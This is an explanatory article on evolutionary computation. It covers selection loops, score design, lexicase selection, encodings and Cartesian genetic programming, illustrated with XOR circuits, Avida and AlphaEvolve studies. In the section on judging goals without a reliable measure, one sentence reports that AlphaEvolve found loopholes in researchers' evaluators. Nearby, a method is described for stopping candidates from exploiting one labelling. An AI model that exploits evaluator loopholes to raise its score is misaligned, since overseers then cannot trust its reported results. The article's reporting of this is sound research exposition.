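# Evolutionary computation: building systems from a measure of what they should do

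## How selection on a score produces a working system

Evolutionary computation is a family of computer search methods modeled on Darwinian evolution. A program keeps a collection of possible solutions to a problem, tests and scores each one, makes altered copies of the better ones and discards the worse ones. It repeats this cycle, often thousands of times. Engineers have used these methods on circuits, robot controllers, neural networks and antennas. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, mention an antenna on NASA's ST5 spacecraft that was the first hardware in space with a computer-evolved design.

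The method suits problems where people know what they want but not how to get it. Altenberg calls these inverse problems in the lecture slides *Evolutionary Computation*. An engineer can compute a circuit's behaviour from its diagram, but there may be no procedure for deriving a circuit from the behaviour alone. Altenberg makes the same point about neural networks and about the simulated swimming and walking creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s. A creature's movement can be calculated from its body and control program, but nobody can run that calculation backwards.

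The designer starts with a black-box system, which is one the designer judges only by its outputs for given inputs. The designer picks a set of inputs I and a measure M that turns outputs into a number. The score of a structure x is F(x) = M(x(I)), where x(I) are the outputs of x on those inputs. The goal is to find an x whose score is as high as possible, or at least high enough to count as success. Because the score depends only on outputs, two circuits with different wiring but the same outputs get the same score.

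A 2008 blog post, The AI Project's *Evolutionary computation and AI engineering*, writes the same idea as Goals(Measure(Outputs(Inputs))) and concludes that evolutionary computation "seems to act as a universal behavioral to structural specification converter". A behavioural specification states what a system's outputs must be, and a structural one lists its parts and how they connect. The post's unnamed author left open how far, and under what conditions, evolution can do this conversion, which is most of the difficulty. It is "universal" in the weak sense that the search accepts any score someone can compute. But as Eiben and Smith point out, an algorithm may be able to search a problem's space of solutions and still search it badly.

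Logic-synthesis programs, like evolution, turn a description of what a system should do into a design that does it. Chip designers routinely use them to translate a description of a circuit's behaviour into gates. These programs work because engineers understand how gates combine. Evolutionary search can work without that understanding, as long as there is a way to test each candidate.

### The loop

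A candidate is one proposed system, such as a circuit, a program or a neural network. The computer stores it in a form that can be copied and altered, often a string of bits, and a rule turns this form into the working system. The form and the rule together make up the encoding. Researchers borrow terms from biology and call the stored form the genotype and the working system the phenotype. An evaluator, which may be a program, a simulator or a physical test, runs the candidate and returns its score, usually called "fitness" in the literature. One test of one candidate is an evaluation, and researchers usually measure the work a search takes in evaluations because testing tends to take most of the time.

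The candidates that the program holds at one moment form the population, and one pass through the cycle is a generation. A simple version looks like this:

```
population = N random candidates
evaluate every candidate in population
until a score is high enough or the budget runs out:
    offspring = empty list
    repeat N times:
        pick two parents, favouring high scores
        child = crossover of the two parents
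        mutate child
        evaluate child
        add child to offspring
    population = best N of population and offspring
return the candidate with the best score
```

Nearly all the random candidates at the start are bad, but selection can still work as long as some are less bad than others. Selection is the rule that favors better-scoring candidates when the program picks parents and again when it decides which candidates stay in the population. Many authors call this second step, the last line of the loop, replacement or survival selection.

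The designer chooses how strongly selection favours high scores. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, a study of evolving logic circuits, picked parents with a probability proportional to e^(30F), where F is the fraction of correct outputs minus a penalty for the number of gates. If two circuits have the same number of gates but one gets one more case right out of sixteen, that circuit is about 6.5 times as likely to become a parent. The study ran local populations of 1,000 circuits for 100,000 generations, or a hundred million evaluations per population.

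Replacement can also be done in more than one way. The pseudocode in *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2015) allows survivors to be chosen from parents and offspring together or from the offspring alone. The seven-step algorithm in *Artificial Evolution* (Husbands, Harvey and colleagues, 1997) replaces the whole population each generation. The best score can then fall from one generation to the next, because a good parent's offspring may all score worse than it did. In the version above, the best score cannot fall, provided the evaluator always gives the same candidate the same score.

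New candidates are produced by mutation, which changes one parent at random, for instance by flipping a few bits, and by crossover, which combines parts of two parents. Neither operation uses the score, so all the direction in the search comes from selection. *GUIDE* (2007) describes a graphical tool for assembling evolutionary algorithms. Because selection doesn't depend on the encoding, the tool keeps selection and replacement in a separate engine that handles any objects with a score, whatever their genotypes.

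Without variation, selection would only fill the population with copies of the best random candidate. Variation without selection would change candidates with no tendency to improve them. Together they make progress to the extent that altered copies of a good candidate tend to be good too, which Eiben and Smith call the heredity principle. They also list "assumption-free" among the attractions of evolutionary algorithms. The designer doesn't have to write down any assumptions, but the heredity principle is itself an assumption about the problem, and it can fail.

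Researchers use the term fitness landscape for the set of all candidates and their scores, where candidates one variation step apart are neighbours. When neighbours have similar scores, the landscape has slopes that selection can climb. The climb can end at a local optimum, a candidate that no neighbour scores higher than, even though better candidates exist elsewhere.

### XOR from NAND gates

A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Engineers can build any logic function from NAND gates alone. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved circuits of NAND gates from random genotypes and scored each circuit by the fraction of input combinations for which it gave the right output. They chose goals that contained the functions XOR ("exclusive or") and EQ because these are the hardest two-input functions to build from NAND gates. XOR outputs 1 when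 its two inputs differ, and EQ outputs 1 when they are equal.

Their goals had four inputs. A single XOR has two, so its truth table has four rows and a candidate can score from 0 to 4. Let each candidate have four gates. Its genotype lists the two signals that feed each gate, which may be the inputs a and b or the output of an earlier gate, and names the gate that supplies the output of the whole circuit. This wiring solves the problem:

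- n1 = NAND(a, b)
- n2 = NAND(a, n1)
- n3 = NAND(b, n1)
- output = NAND(n2, n3)

| a | b | XOR (wanted) | n1 | n2 | n3 | NAND(n2, n3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct rows | | | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A candidate that uses n1 as its output scores 3. One that uses n2 scores 1, which is worse than a circuit that always outputs 0 and gets two rows right. A score of 1 is the lowest that four gates can produce, since a score of 0 would require EQ, which takes five. The full circuit scores 4, even though two of its gates get this lowest score when tested alone. A method that built circuits gate by gate and kept only the gates that scored well would discard both.

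Evolutionary search avoids that mistake because it scores whole candidates. A run might reach the full circuit as follows. An early candidate takes its output from n1 and scores 3. Its other gates have no effect on the output, so mutations can rewire them without changing the score. After several such mutations, the second gate might compute n2 and the fourth might have n2 on both of its inputs. If a mutation then moves the output to the fourth gate, the circuit computes "a and not b", which also scores 3. The third gate is still unused, so it can keep changing until it computes n3. One more mutation switches one input of the fourth gate from n2 to n3, and the score rises to 4.

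Only the last of these steps raised the score. The others happened by chance, and were possible only because the program let a child replace a parent with an equal score. (With some scores, steps that lead away from the best candidates even raise the score.) Chance is enough here because the encoding allows only 57,600 candidates, of which 32, or 1 in 1,800, compute XOR. A computer could try them all. With twelve gates instead of four, there are (13!)² wirings, about 4 × 10^19, which is too many to try.

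Longer searches contain the same mixture of useful, neutral and harmful steps. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied self-copying programs that received extra running time for performing logic functions. They traced the ancestry of a program that could perform EQ, the hardest function in their set, back to a starting program that could perform none. EQ appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 had raised fitness, 48 had not changed it and 18 had lowered it. The step just before EQ appeared removed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQ, the program could no longer perform EQ. Rejecting every mutation that lowered fitness would have blocked this route to EQ, though other routes exist.

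### Fixing some parts and evolving the rest

The AI Project recommends a mixed specification, in which people design the blocks they understand and evolution supplies those whose structure is hard to find. In the XOR example, suppose the designer fixes the first gate as NAND(a, b) and the last as the output gate, with the second and third gates feeding it. The two remaining gates can then be wired in 144 ways, 8 of which work, so the share of correct candidates rises from 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 18.

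Such help can make the goal unreachable if the designer supplies a wrong block. For example, if the designer fixes the first gate as NAND(a, a), no four-gate circuit that starts with it computes XOR, however long the search runs. The post also argues that such help only speeds evolution up, which therefore seems too generous.

Deciding what to fix therefore means judging which parts people understand. Husbands and colleagues, who evolved controllers for a camera-guided robot at the University of Sussex, fixed the robot's body and motors and the properties of the individual artificial neurons, and gave every connection the same weight. They left evolution to determine the network's wiring and the position and size of the three circular patches of the camera image that supplied its input. They evolved the patches along with the wiring because they believed that the best sensors and the best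 controller depend on each other, and that people design complex systems well only when they can divide them into nearly separate parts. Their approach needed no assumptions about how the robot should produce a behaviour, as long as the evaluation included that behaviour directly or implicitly.

Mixed specification is now common in evolutionary search over source code, where a language model writes the new candidates. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) typically gave their system, FunSearch, a fixed program skeleton. For one problem, the skeleton built a set of vectors by repeatedly adding the allowed vector with the highest priority, and the search evolved only the function that computed priorities. The researchers accept that a skeleton may exclude some good programs, but they found that it improved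 results overall because the language model no longer had to rewrite, and make mistakes in, parts that people already knew how to write. In AlphaEvolve, a later system of the same kind, the user marks the code to be evolved as an "evolve block". *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a use of AlphaEvolve in which only that block changed, while the simulation and the scoring stayed fixed.

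### The main families, and the difference from gradient descent

The idea of solving problems by artificial evolution is about as old as the computer, and Eiben and Smith cite a 1948 report by Alan Turing as an early source. Separate groups then developed it under different names. Genetic algorithms, which John Holland set out in a 1975 book, typically evolve strings of symbols and rely heavily on crossover. Evolution strategies, which came from work on technical optimisation by Ingo Rechenberg (1973) and Hans-Paul Schwefel (1977), mostly adjust lists of numbers. Genetic programming, the subject of a 1992 book by John Koza, evolves computer programs. Neuroevolution evolves a neural network's weights, its structure, or both, and grew from several lines of work that Xin Yao surveyed in 1999.

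The older branches merged into one field in the 1990s. *Evolutionary Computing* calls them "dialects" that share one general scheme and differ in technical details. That is a fair description of the loop, but the choice of encoding can determine whether a search succeeds.

Most neural networks get their weights through gradient descent, which computes the derivative of an error with respect to every adjustable number in the system and then moves each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method needs numbers that can vary continuously and an error with usable derivatives. The XOR search has neither, because a wire runs to either n1 or n2 and the score jumps from one whole number to another. An evolutionary algorithm, by contrast, assumes nothing about the objective except that someone can evaluate it, according to *Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing*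 (2021).

The drawback of this freedom is that each evaluation yields little information, only one number for the whole candidate, whereas a gradient gives a direction for every weight in a network. It is less settled how much this matters when no exact gradient is available. Eiben and Smith report a comparison on synthetic test functions in which conventional mathematical methods won when the number of evaluations was small, while an evolution strategy solved a broader class of functions, and to higher precision, when more evaluations were allowed. They also cite a book by Thomas Bäck and colleagues that draws on years of industrial projects and concludes nearly the opposite, that evolution strategies are most useful when very few evaluations are possible. The findings may differ because the first came from synthetic functions and the second from industrial tasks.

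## Turning the wanted outcome into a score

To write down a score, the designer chooses the test inputs and the measure, whether and how to combine the measurements, and what happens to candidates that break a rule. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found that the choice of evaluator greatly affected the quality of the results.

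### Inputs, measurements and penalties

*General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) turns 29 exercises from introductory programming courses into problems for genetic programming. Each problem consists of test cases that pair an input with its correct output. Most problems use 100 to 200 cases for scoring, some hand-picked edge cases and the rest random, and hold back a larger set to check that a winning program also works on new inputs.

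The error measure depends on the kind of output. For numbers, Helmuth and Spector mostly used the absolute error. For printed text, they used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the program's output into the correct text. For true-or-false answers, they could record only whether the answer was right.

The obvious measure can guide the search poorly. In an exercise called X-Word Lines, the goal is a program that prints a text with X words on each line. Helmuth and Spector found no solutions when edit distance was the only measure, probably because a program that merely copies its input already comes close, with only a few spaces and line breaks wrong. They then added two measures, one based on the number of line breaks and one on word counts, and 8 of 100 runs succeeded using lexicase selection, explained below, which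 keeps every error separate. None of 100 runs succeeded with a method that adds the errors together.

A program that crashes has no output to measure, so the evaluator gives it a large fixed error. Candidates that break the rules of the problem need similar treatment. In one problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve had to place n squares inside a unit square, without overlaps, so that their side lengths had the largest possible total. Any arrangement with an overlap, or with a square sticking out, scored minus infinity. This is simple and safe, but an arrangement with a tiny overlap gets the same score as one that is far from valid.

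A graded penalty preserves that difference. Another of their problems was to find a large set A of whole numbers up to N such that, for all a and b in A, ab + 1 is divisible by a square greater than 1. The score was |A|/N minus the number of pairs that broke this rule. Since |A|/N is never more than 1, a single bad pair brings the score to zero or below. So only valid sets could score above zero, and invalid sets with fewer bad pairs tended to score higher than those with more. With a penalty of only 1/N² per bad pair, the set of all numbers up to a large N would have outscored every valid set.

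Designers can also combine the two approaches. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for rules that transform Latin squares, which are grids where each symbol appears once in every row and column. A rule had to restore the original square when applied twice, and nothing else could make up for failing this test. For rules that passed, the score measured how often they turned an "even" square into an "odd" one. A third option is to make invalid candidates impossible to build, as the FunSearch skeleton did by adding only allowed vectors.

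### Graded and all-or-nothing scores

If the XOR search gave a circuit 1 point for getting all four rows right and 0 otherwise, all but 1 in 1,800 candidates would score 0. Selection could not favor one candidate over another until chance produced a correct circuit. Counting correct rows lets selection favor partly correct circuits before then. A score that distinguishes between failures in this way is called a graded score.

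Georgiev and colleagues faced the same choice in a geometric problem, which asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can be arranged so that each touches all the others. Earlier work had proved that they can. The researchers minimised the sum of (2 − d)² over all pairs, where d is the distance between the two axes. This sum is zero only when every pair touches, and it falls whenever a gap gets smaller and nothing else changes. The obvious alternative is to count the touching pairs, from 0 to 21. That count stays the same while a gap shrinks from 1 to 0.001, and a random change almost never creates a contact, because two cylinders touch only if their axes are exactly 2 apart.

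With this score, AlphaEvolve brought the sum for seven cylinders down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. The researchers say the continuous score made the search faster and more successful than a count of contacts did, though they give no figures for searches that used the count. The earlier proof had taken months of computing time, but it established that an exact arrangement exists, while a sum of 10⁻²³ is only very good evidence that there is one nearby. For eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve never got the sum below 0.003. This fits the fact that eight cylinders can be adjusted in only 26 independent ways but have to satisfy 28 contact conditions.

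A graded score can also get very close to a target that is impossible to reach, so someone watching only the score would think the search was nearly finished. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to place 2^(k−2) + 1 points in the plane so that no k of them formed a convex polygon, and the score was the number of these polygons that remained. For every k up to 8, the search got down to one polygon but never to zero. Mathematicians have proved that zero is impossible for k = 4, 5 and 6.

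### Rewards for intermediate steps

For many goals, the designer can't measure how close a program is, because it either performs a function or doesn't. The designer can then reward other functions that might be steps toward the goal. The best-known test of this idea is the 2003 experiment by Lenski and colleagues with self-copying programs, in which the hardest function was EQ (written EQU in their paper).

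The programs lived in a software system called Avida. Each run began with 3,600 identical copies of a program that was 50 instructions long and could copy itself but could not perform any logic function. Copying introduced random errors, and every new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent, so programs that copied themselves faster spread. Only one of the 26 available instructions was a logic operation, NAND. A program that read in strings of 32 bits and output the correct result of a rewarded function received more running time:

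| Function | Running time multiplied by |
|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 16 |
| EQ | 32 |

The multipliers compounded, so a program that performed all nine functions ran about 33 million times faster than one of the same length that performed none. Each reward required all 32 bits to be correct, so the score was graded only because there were nine functions to reward.

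With all nine rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQ. None did in another 50 populations where the researchers rewarded only EQ. The difference is far too large to be chance, and it arose even though the second group tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones per population against 12.2 million in the first group, because its programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of length 50.

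Lenski and colleagues then removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, in all 36 possible ways, and ran ten populations for each. EQ evolved at least once in every case and in 124 of the 360 populations (34 percent). The rate was 46 percent when every function earned a reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. EQ could therefore evolve without a reward for any particular simpler function, but it did not evolve when none of them were rewarded. The simpler functions helped by providing instructions that EQ could also use. In one program that the researchers took apart, EQ depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which were also needed for simpler functions.

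The researchers expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding functions from which EQ could be built. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this, since it holds that complex features arise from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good answer about biology, but for engineers the result is also a warning that they have to supply useful intermediate goals themselves. Choosing the goals took little foresight in this case, because the researchers rewarded every logic function of one or two inputs except the trivial one that repeats its input. Setting the size of the rewards took more knowledge. The researchers doubled the reward for each additional NAND operation that a function needs at minimum, so they had to know how these functions are built.

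In Avida all the rewards were available from the start, and a population could earn them in any order. In incremental evolution, the designer instead sets the order, scoring candidates on an easy version of the task until the population does well and then switching to a harder one. A robot might first have to approach a large, stationary target and later a small, moving one. This keeps the score informative at every stage, but a fixed order can force the search through a stage it doesn't need. In Avida, none of the eight simpler functions had to be present just before EQ appeared, since each was missing from the immediate parent of at least one program that first performed EQ.

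AlphaEvolve often gets a similar effect without planned stages. In its search mode, each evolved program is a search method that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Early in a run, a broad, crude search may be enough. As the best construction gets better, it becomes harder to improve, and methods that make fine adjustments may take over.

### Pareto dominance

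Designers often want several things at once, such as a circuit that is both accurate and small. One solution is to combine the measurements, as the study of evolving logic circuits did when it subtracted a penalty for each gate. This requires an exchange rate between accuracy and gates before anyone knows what trade-offs are available. Consider three circuits:

| Circuit | Correct outputs | Gates |
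|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20 |
| B | 90% | 10 |
| C | 88% | 15 |

A has the best combined score if the penalty per gate is less than half a percentage point, and B does if the penalty is larger. C never has the best score, because B is both more accurate and smaller.

One candidate Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, in this case A and B. Multi-objective algorithms favour candidates that are on or near this front and spread out along it, so that the designer can choose from a range of trade-offs at the end.

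Treating every test case as a separate objective tends to fail, as Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014) explain in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*. Pareto methods usually handle two objectives and rarely more than five, whereas a genetic programming problem may have 100 test cases. If two candidates' results on different cases were independent and never tied, one would dominate the other with probability 1/2 for two cases, 1/512 for ten, and about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred. Real results are correlated, so the true figures are less extreme, but with many cases almost every candidate ends up on the Pareto front, and selection has little basis for choosing among them.

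### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection compares candidates on one test case at a time instead of adding their errors into a single score. For each parent it chooses, the program shuffles the test cases and starts with the whole population. It keeps only the candidates with the lowest error on the first case, then only those among them with the lowest error on the second, and so on until one is left. If several remain after the last case, it picks one of them at random.

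The usual alternative is tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and picks the one with the lowest total error. (Ranking by average error gives the same result when every candidate takes the same tests.) *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2019) gives an example of two programs meant to compute x₁² − x₂ on three cases. The first has errors of 7, 12 and 8.5. The second is off by 103 on the first case, crashes on the second, which counts as an error of a million, and is off by only 0.01 on the third. Its total error is so much higher that it would lose any tournament that included the first program. If these two were the whole population, lexicase selection would still pick the second program one time in three, whenever the third case came first.

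Such a specialist may have solved part of the problem that the others have not, and lexicase selection gives it a chance to pass that part on. The method suits what Helmuth, Spector and Matheson call uncompromising problems, where a solution has to do as well as possible on every case. Most programming tasks are of this kind. A combined score is more appropriate for something like a wind turbine that has to cope with both weak and strong winds, where a compromise may be the best anyone can build.

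Helmuth and Spector compared the two methods on their 29 programming problems, with 100 runs per problem and tournaments of seven. They counted a run as successful only if its program also passed the tests they had held back. Lexicase selection solved 22 problems at least once and tournament selection solved 13. Some of the individual results were:

| Problem | Successes with tournament | Successes with lexicase |
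|---|---|---|
| String Lengths Backwards | 7 | 66 |
| Replace Space with Newline | 8 | 51 |
| Negative to Zero | 10 | 45 |
| Syllables | 1 | 18 |
| Vector Average | 14 | 16 |
| Smallest | 75 | 81 |

The advantage also appeared in a broader comparison. Helmuth and Abdelhady (2020), in *Benchmarking Parent Selection for Program Synthesis by Genetic Programming*, tested 21 selection methods on 12 of these problems. Over ten of the problems, ordinary lexicase selection had an average rank of 6.2 and tournament selection 15.2, and the ten best methods were all based on lexicase.

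To find out whether specialists were the reason, Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector removed the candidates with the worst total error before selecting parents. On all eight problems, lexicase selection found fewer solutions the more candidates they removed. Tournament selection showed no significant trend on any of them, as expected, since it rarely picks such candidates. This is fairly direct evidence, but the filter also reduced the population's diversity on most problems, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

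In the worst case, the running time of lexicase selection grows with the square of the population size, while tournament selection's grows in proportion to it. Lexicase selection has no setting of its own comparable to tournament size, but *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) describes population size and number of generations as "hidden" parameters on which its performance depends.

Its advantage may also be narrower than the programming results suggest. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) studied symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data points. Because exact ties are rare with continuous errors, they used a relaxed version of lexicase selection that also keeps candidates close to the best on each case. When every generation used all the training data, tournament selection did significantly worse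 on two of their three artificial problems. When each generation used only a tenth of the data, the two methods performed about equally well, and tournament selection was much faster. These results and the programming results can both be right, because the data sets here were small, with at most 240 points, and a formula that fits reasonably well everywhere is useful in a way that a program that fails some of its tests is not.

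### Noisy scores and cheap substitutes

Some evaluators return a different score each time they test the same candidate, for example because a robot starts from a slightly different position. Selection then favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. If the program keeps the best candidates from the parents and offspring combined, one lucky score can preserve a mediocre candidate for many generations unless the program tests it again. Averaging repeated tests reduces the random error, but halving it takes four times as many evaluations.

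Sometimes the lowest score across several tests is a better summary than the average. Bérczi tested candidates on several randomly relabelled copies of the same mathematical object and used the lowest score, or something close to it. A candidate that exploited one labelling would do badly on another copy, and its good result on the first would not raise its overall score.

Geiger and colleagues introduced a different sort of noise by scoring candidates on a random tenth of the data, which is less accurate but takes only a tenth of the work. They ran every method for the same number of generations, so the runs with less data used far fewer tests in total, but those runs still produced better formulas on the larger problems. One reason is that a candidate can't survive for long by fitting the peculiarities of a few points when the points keep changing. Helmuth and Abdelhady compared several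 methods and found that lexicase selection on random subsets of the cases did best, with an average rank of 2.2. They attribute this to the extra generations that scoring on fewer cases made possible. Random subsets can leave out an important case for several generations. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes a method that uses the population's results to choose more varied cases, which significantly improved success rates on programming problems.

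A substitute can also replace the measurement itself. Georgiev and colleagues wanted wave patterns on a sphere whose highest peak was low relative to their overall size. Finding the highest peak takes a lot of computation, so they scored the average of the fourth power of the wave's height, which they could calculate exactly from known formulas. Every pattern with low peaks has a low fourth-power average, but a pattern with a single narrow, high peak can also have a low average, so a good result on the substitute still needs checking against the original measure.

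### Goals without a reliable automatic measure

Nobody has a program that reliably scores some goals, such as whether a picture is attractive or whether a scientific hypothesis is worth pursuing. One approach is to let a person select. In the Biomorphs program that Richard Dawkins described in 1986, the user looks at a set of branching figures on a screen and picks the one that will have offspring. The user doesn't have to explain the choice or even apply the same standard twice. However, a person can judge far fewer candidates than a program can. An average Avida population with all nine rewards tested 12.2 million different programs, and a person judging one per second would need 141 days without a break to judge that many.

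Language models can judge much faster, and researchers now use them to rank hypotheses and review papers. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) compares such systems with AlphaEvolve and with programs that search for mathematical proofs. Li argues that the evidence for a candidate is much stronger when tests or a proof checker can evaluate it. Sakana AI's AI Scientist, for example, automates machine-learning research from idea to manuscript. In Li's view, a high review score for one of its papers supports the claim that the system can produce much of a research project, but does not establish that it makes scientific discoveries in general. Li's argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it, but Georgiev and colleagues ran into a practical version of the problem. They list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve found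 in their evaluators.

Researchers can also use a weak judge only to choose which candidates get a better test. In the multi-agent systems that Li discusses, such as Google's Co-Scientist, language models propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, and people then test some of them in the laboratory. A laboratory can test far fewer hypotheses than a model can rank, so a good idea that the model ranks low may never get tested.

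## How candidates are encoded and varied

The score determines which candidates survive, but the search can only produce candidates that the encoding can express. The XOR search, for instance, could not have found an EQ circuit, because EQ takes five gates and the genotypes had room for only four. The encoding and the variation operators also determine which candidates are neighbours, and so whether a good candidate has a better neighbour.

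Suppose each candidate is a number from 0 to 15, stored as four bits, and the score rises the closer the number is to 8. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000. Flipping one bit of 0111 gives 15, 3, 5 or 6, which are all further from 8, so 7 is a local optimum. In Gray code, another way of writing numbers in bits, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100. One flip now turns 7 into 8, so 7 is no longer a local optimum, even though the candidates and their scores are the same. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, mention that Gray codes can greatly improve a genetic algorithm's performance on some problems. Igel and Sendhoff, in *Genesis of Organic Computing Systems*, describe the encoding and its operators as a way for designers to build in what they already know about a problem.

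### Strings, trees, graphs and growth rules

Bit strings work well when the designer knows how many choices make up a candidate. One-point crossover cuts two strings at the same place and swaps the ends. For example, cutting 11110000 and 00110011 in the middle gives 11110011 and 00110000. Every child is a valid string of the same length, but the fixed length limits how complex a candidate can become.

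Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree, which can grow. Here are two small programs:

```
A: (x * x) + 1         B: (x + 2) * 3

      +                      *
     / \                    / \
    *   1                  +   3
   / \                    / \
  x   x                  x   2
```

Crossover swaps a subtree of one parent with a subtree of the other. If the parents are A = (x * x) + 1 and B = (x + 2) * 3, swapping x * x in A with x + 2 in B gives the children (x + 2) + 1 and (x * x) * 3. Mutation replaces a subtree with a new random one. For example, replacing the 1 in A with x − 2 gives (x * x) + (x − 2).

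All three results are valid programs, but they don't necessarily behave like their parents. For x = 5, A returns 26 and B returns 21. The mutant returns 28, close to A's result, while the two crossover children return 8 and 75. Trees can also get larger without getting better, a common problem known as bloat (White, 2014, *An Overview of Schema Theory*).

A tree has to store a second copy of a subtree to use its result twice, whereas in a graph several later nodes can read the same node's output. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming on Max* (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, 2026) studies how much this matters on a test problem where the goal is to produce the largest possible number from a constant by adding and multiplying, with a limit on the depth of the program. If the constant is 2 and the depth limit is 3, the best program computes 2 + 2 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 16, then 16 × 16 =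 256. A tree needs 15 nodes for this, and a graph needs three operations. At depth 20, the tree has about two million nodes and the graph has 20 operations.

A simple search over graphs provably needs at most on the order of (log n)⁹ evaluations on average, where n is the size of the best tree. Earlier work had shown that a comparable search over trees needs at least on the order of n log n. Graphs therefore have an exponential advantage for very large n, but the proof doesn't establish an advantage at ordinary sizes. If constant factors are ignored, (log n)⁹ becomes smaller than n log n only when the tree has hundreds of billions of nodes or more. The search over graphs may actually need far fewer evaluations than the bound allows.

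A genotype can also hold growth rules, which are instructions for building the system, and one instruction can produce many parts. *Evolutionary Design of Artificial Neural Networks Using a Descriptive Encoding Language* (Jung, 2007) contrasts this approach with direct encodings of neural networks, which list every connection in a matrix. A matrix for 1,000 neurons has a million entries, and a search has to set each one correctly on its own. A growth rule can describe a regular pattern of connections briefly, but changing the rule alters every part it produces, so it is hard to correct just one connection.

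### Neutral changes in Cartesian genetic programming

In Cartesian genetic programming, the genotype is a list of whole numbers that describes a graph. Each node has one number for its function and others for the inputs or earlier nodes it reads, and a final number identifies the node that supplies the output. A node is active if a path leads from it to the output. Mutations to inactive nodes don't change the score, so useful parts can form while inactive, as they did in the XOR example.

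A popular mutation operator changes randomly chosen numbers in the genotype until it has changed one that belongs to an active node, so the inactive part may change several times between evaluations. These changes last only if a child can replace a parent with the same score.

Miller and Thomson, in *Cartesian Genetic Programming*, tested whether that rule matters. The task was to evolve a program that steers a simulated ant along a broken trail so that it eats all 89 pieces of food within 600 steps. Both versions of the search kept the best program and made four mutated copies of it each generation. The first version accepted copies that scored at least as well as the best program, and the second accepted only copies that scored better. At a mutation rate of 14 percent, the first version solved the task in 93 of 100 runs and the second in 39. The second did best at higher mutation rates,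 but solved the task in at most 52 of 100 runs.

Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions*, found a similar effect for circuits that must output 1 only when all n inputs are 1. With D gates available, they proved an upper bound on the order of nD⁵ evaluations for a search that accepts only improvements, and nD⁴ for one that also accepts equal scores. These upper bounds can't prove that the second search is faster, but accepting equal scores also showed a clear gain in their experiments. Part of the benefit came from gates connected to the output that contribute nothing to the score, so neutral change isn't limited to inactive nodes.

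In *Embedding Landscape Neutrality to Build a Bridge from the Conventional*, Vassilev and Miller use the term neutral network for a connected set of genotypes with equal scores. A search can start from a correct conventional circuit and move through such a network, keeping the circuit correct, until it reaches a smaller design. In *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits*, Vassilev, Job and Miller (2000) used this method to obtain a 23-gate circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. The best conventional design they knew of needed 30 gates. For four-bit numbers, they reduced the circuit from 64 gates to 57.

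Neutral change has no direction, however, and may make no progress if nearly the whole landscape is flat. Dang and colleagues also studied circuits made only of XOR gates that have to compute the XOR of all n inputs. A circuit that leaves out any inputs is right on exactly half of the cases, whether it leaves out one or nearly all of them. They proved that the search takes exponential time when the number of gates is at least n − 1 and not too far above n. M. Collins's *Finding Needles in Haystacks Is Harder with Neutrality* (2006) found that, on a related problem, a simple random sampling method did considerably better than Cartesian genetic programming, whose encoding made it sample solutions less often than their share of the space would suggest.

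The selection scheme can also waste the advantage. Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2017) evolved digital circuits with two kinds of evolution strategy. One kept a single parent and made several children from it, while the other kept a population of parents and added one child at a time. The first did much better. In the second, parents whose children still worked left more survivors, so selection favoured simple circuits that mutation rarely damaged but also rarely improved.

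### Schemata and the Royal Road

Researchers who work with Cartesian genetic programming often leave out crossover, although it was the main source of progress in John Holland's theory of genetic algorithms. A schema is a pattern in which \* stands for either bit, so 11\*\*\*\*\*\* matches every eight-bit string that begins with two 1s. Every string matches many schemata, so scoring one string provides a little evidence about each of those schemata. According to the building-block hypothesis, a genetic algorithm works by finding short schemata with few fixed bits and above-average scores, then using crossover to combine them into longer and better ones.

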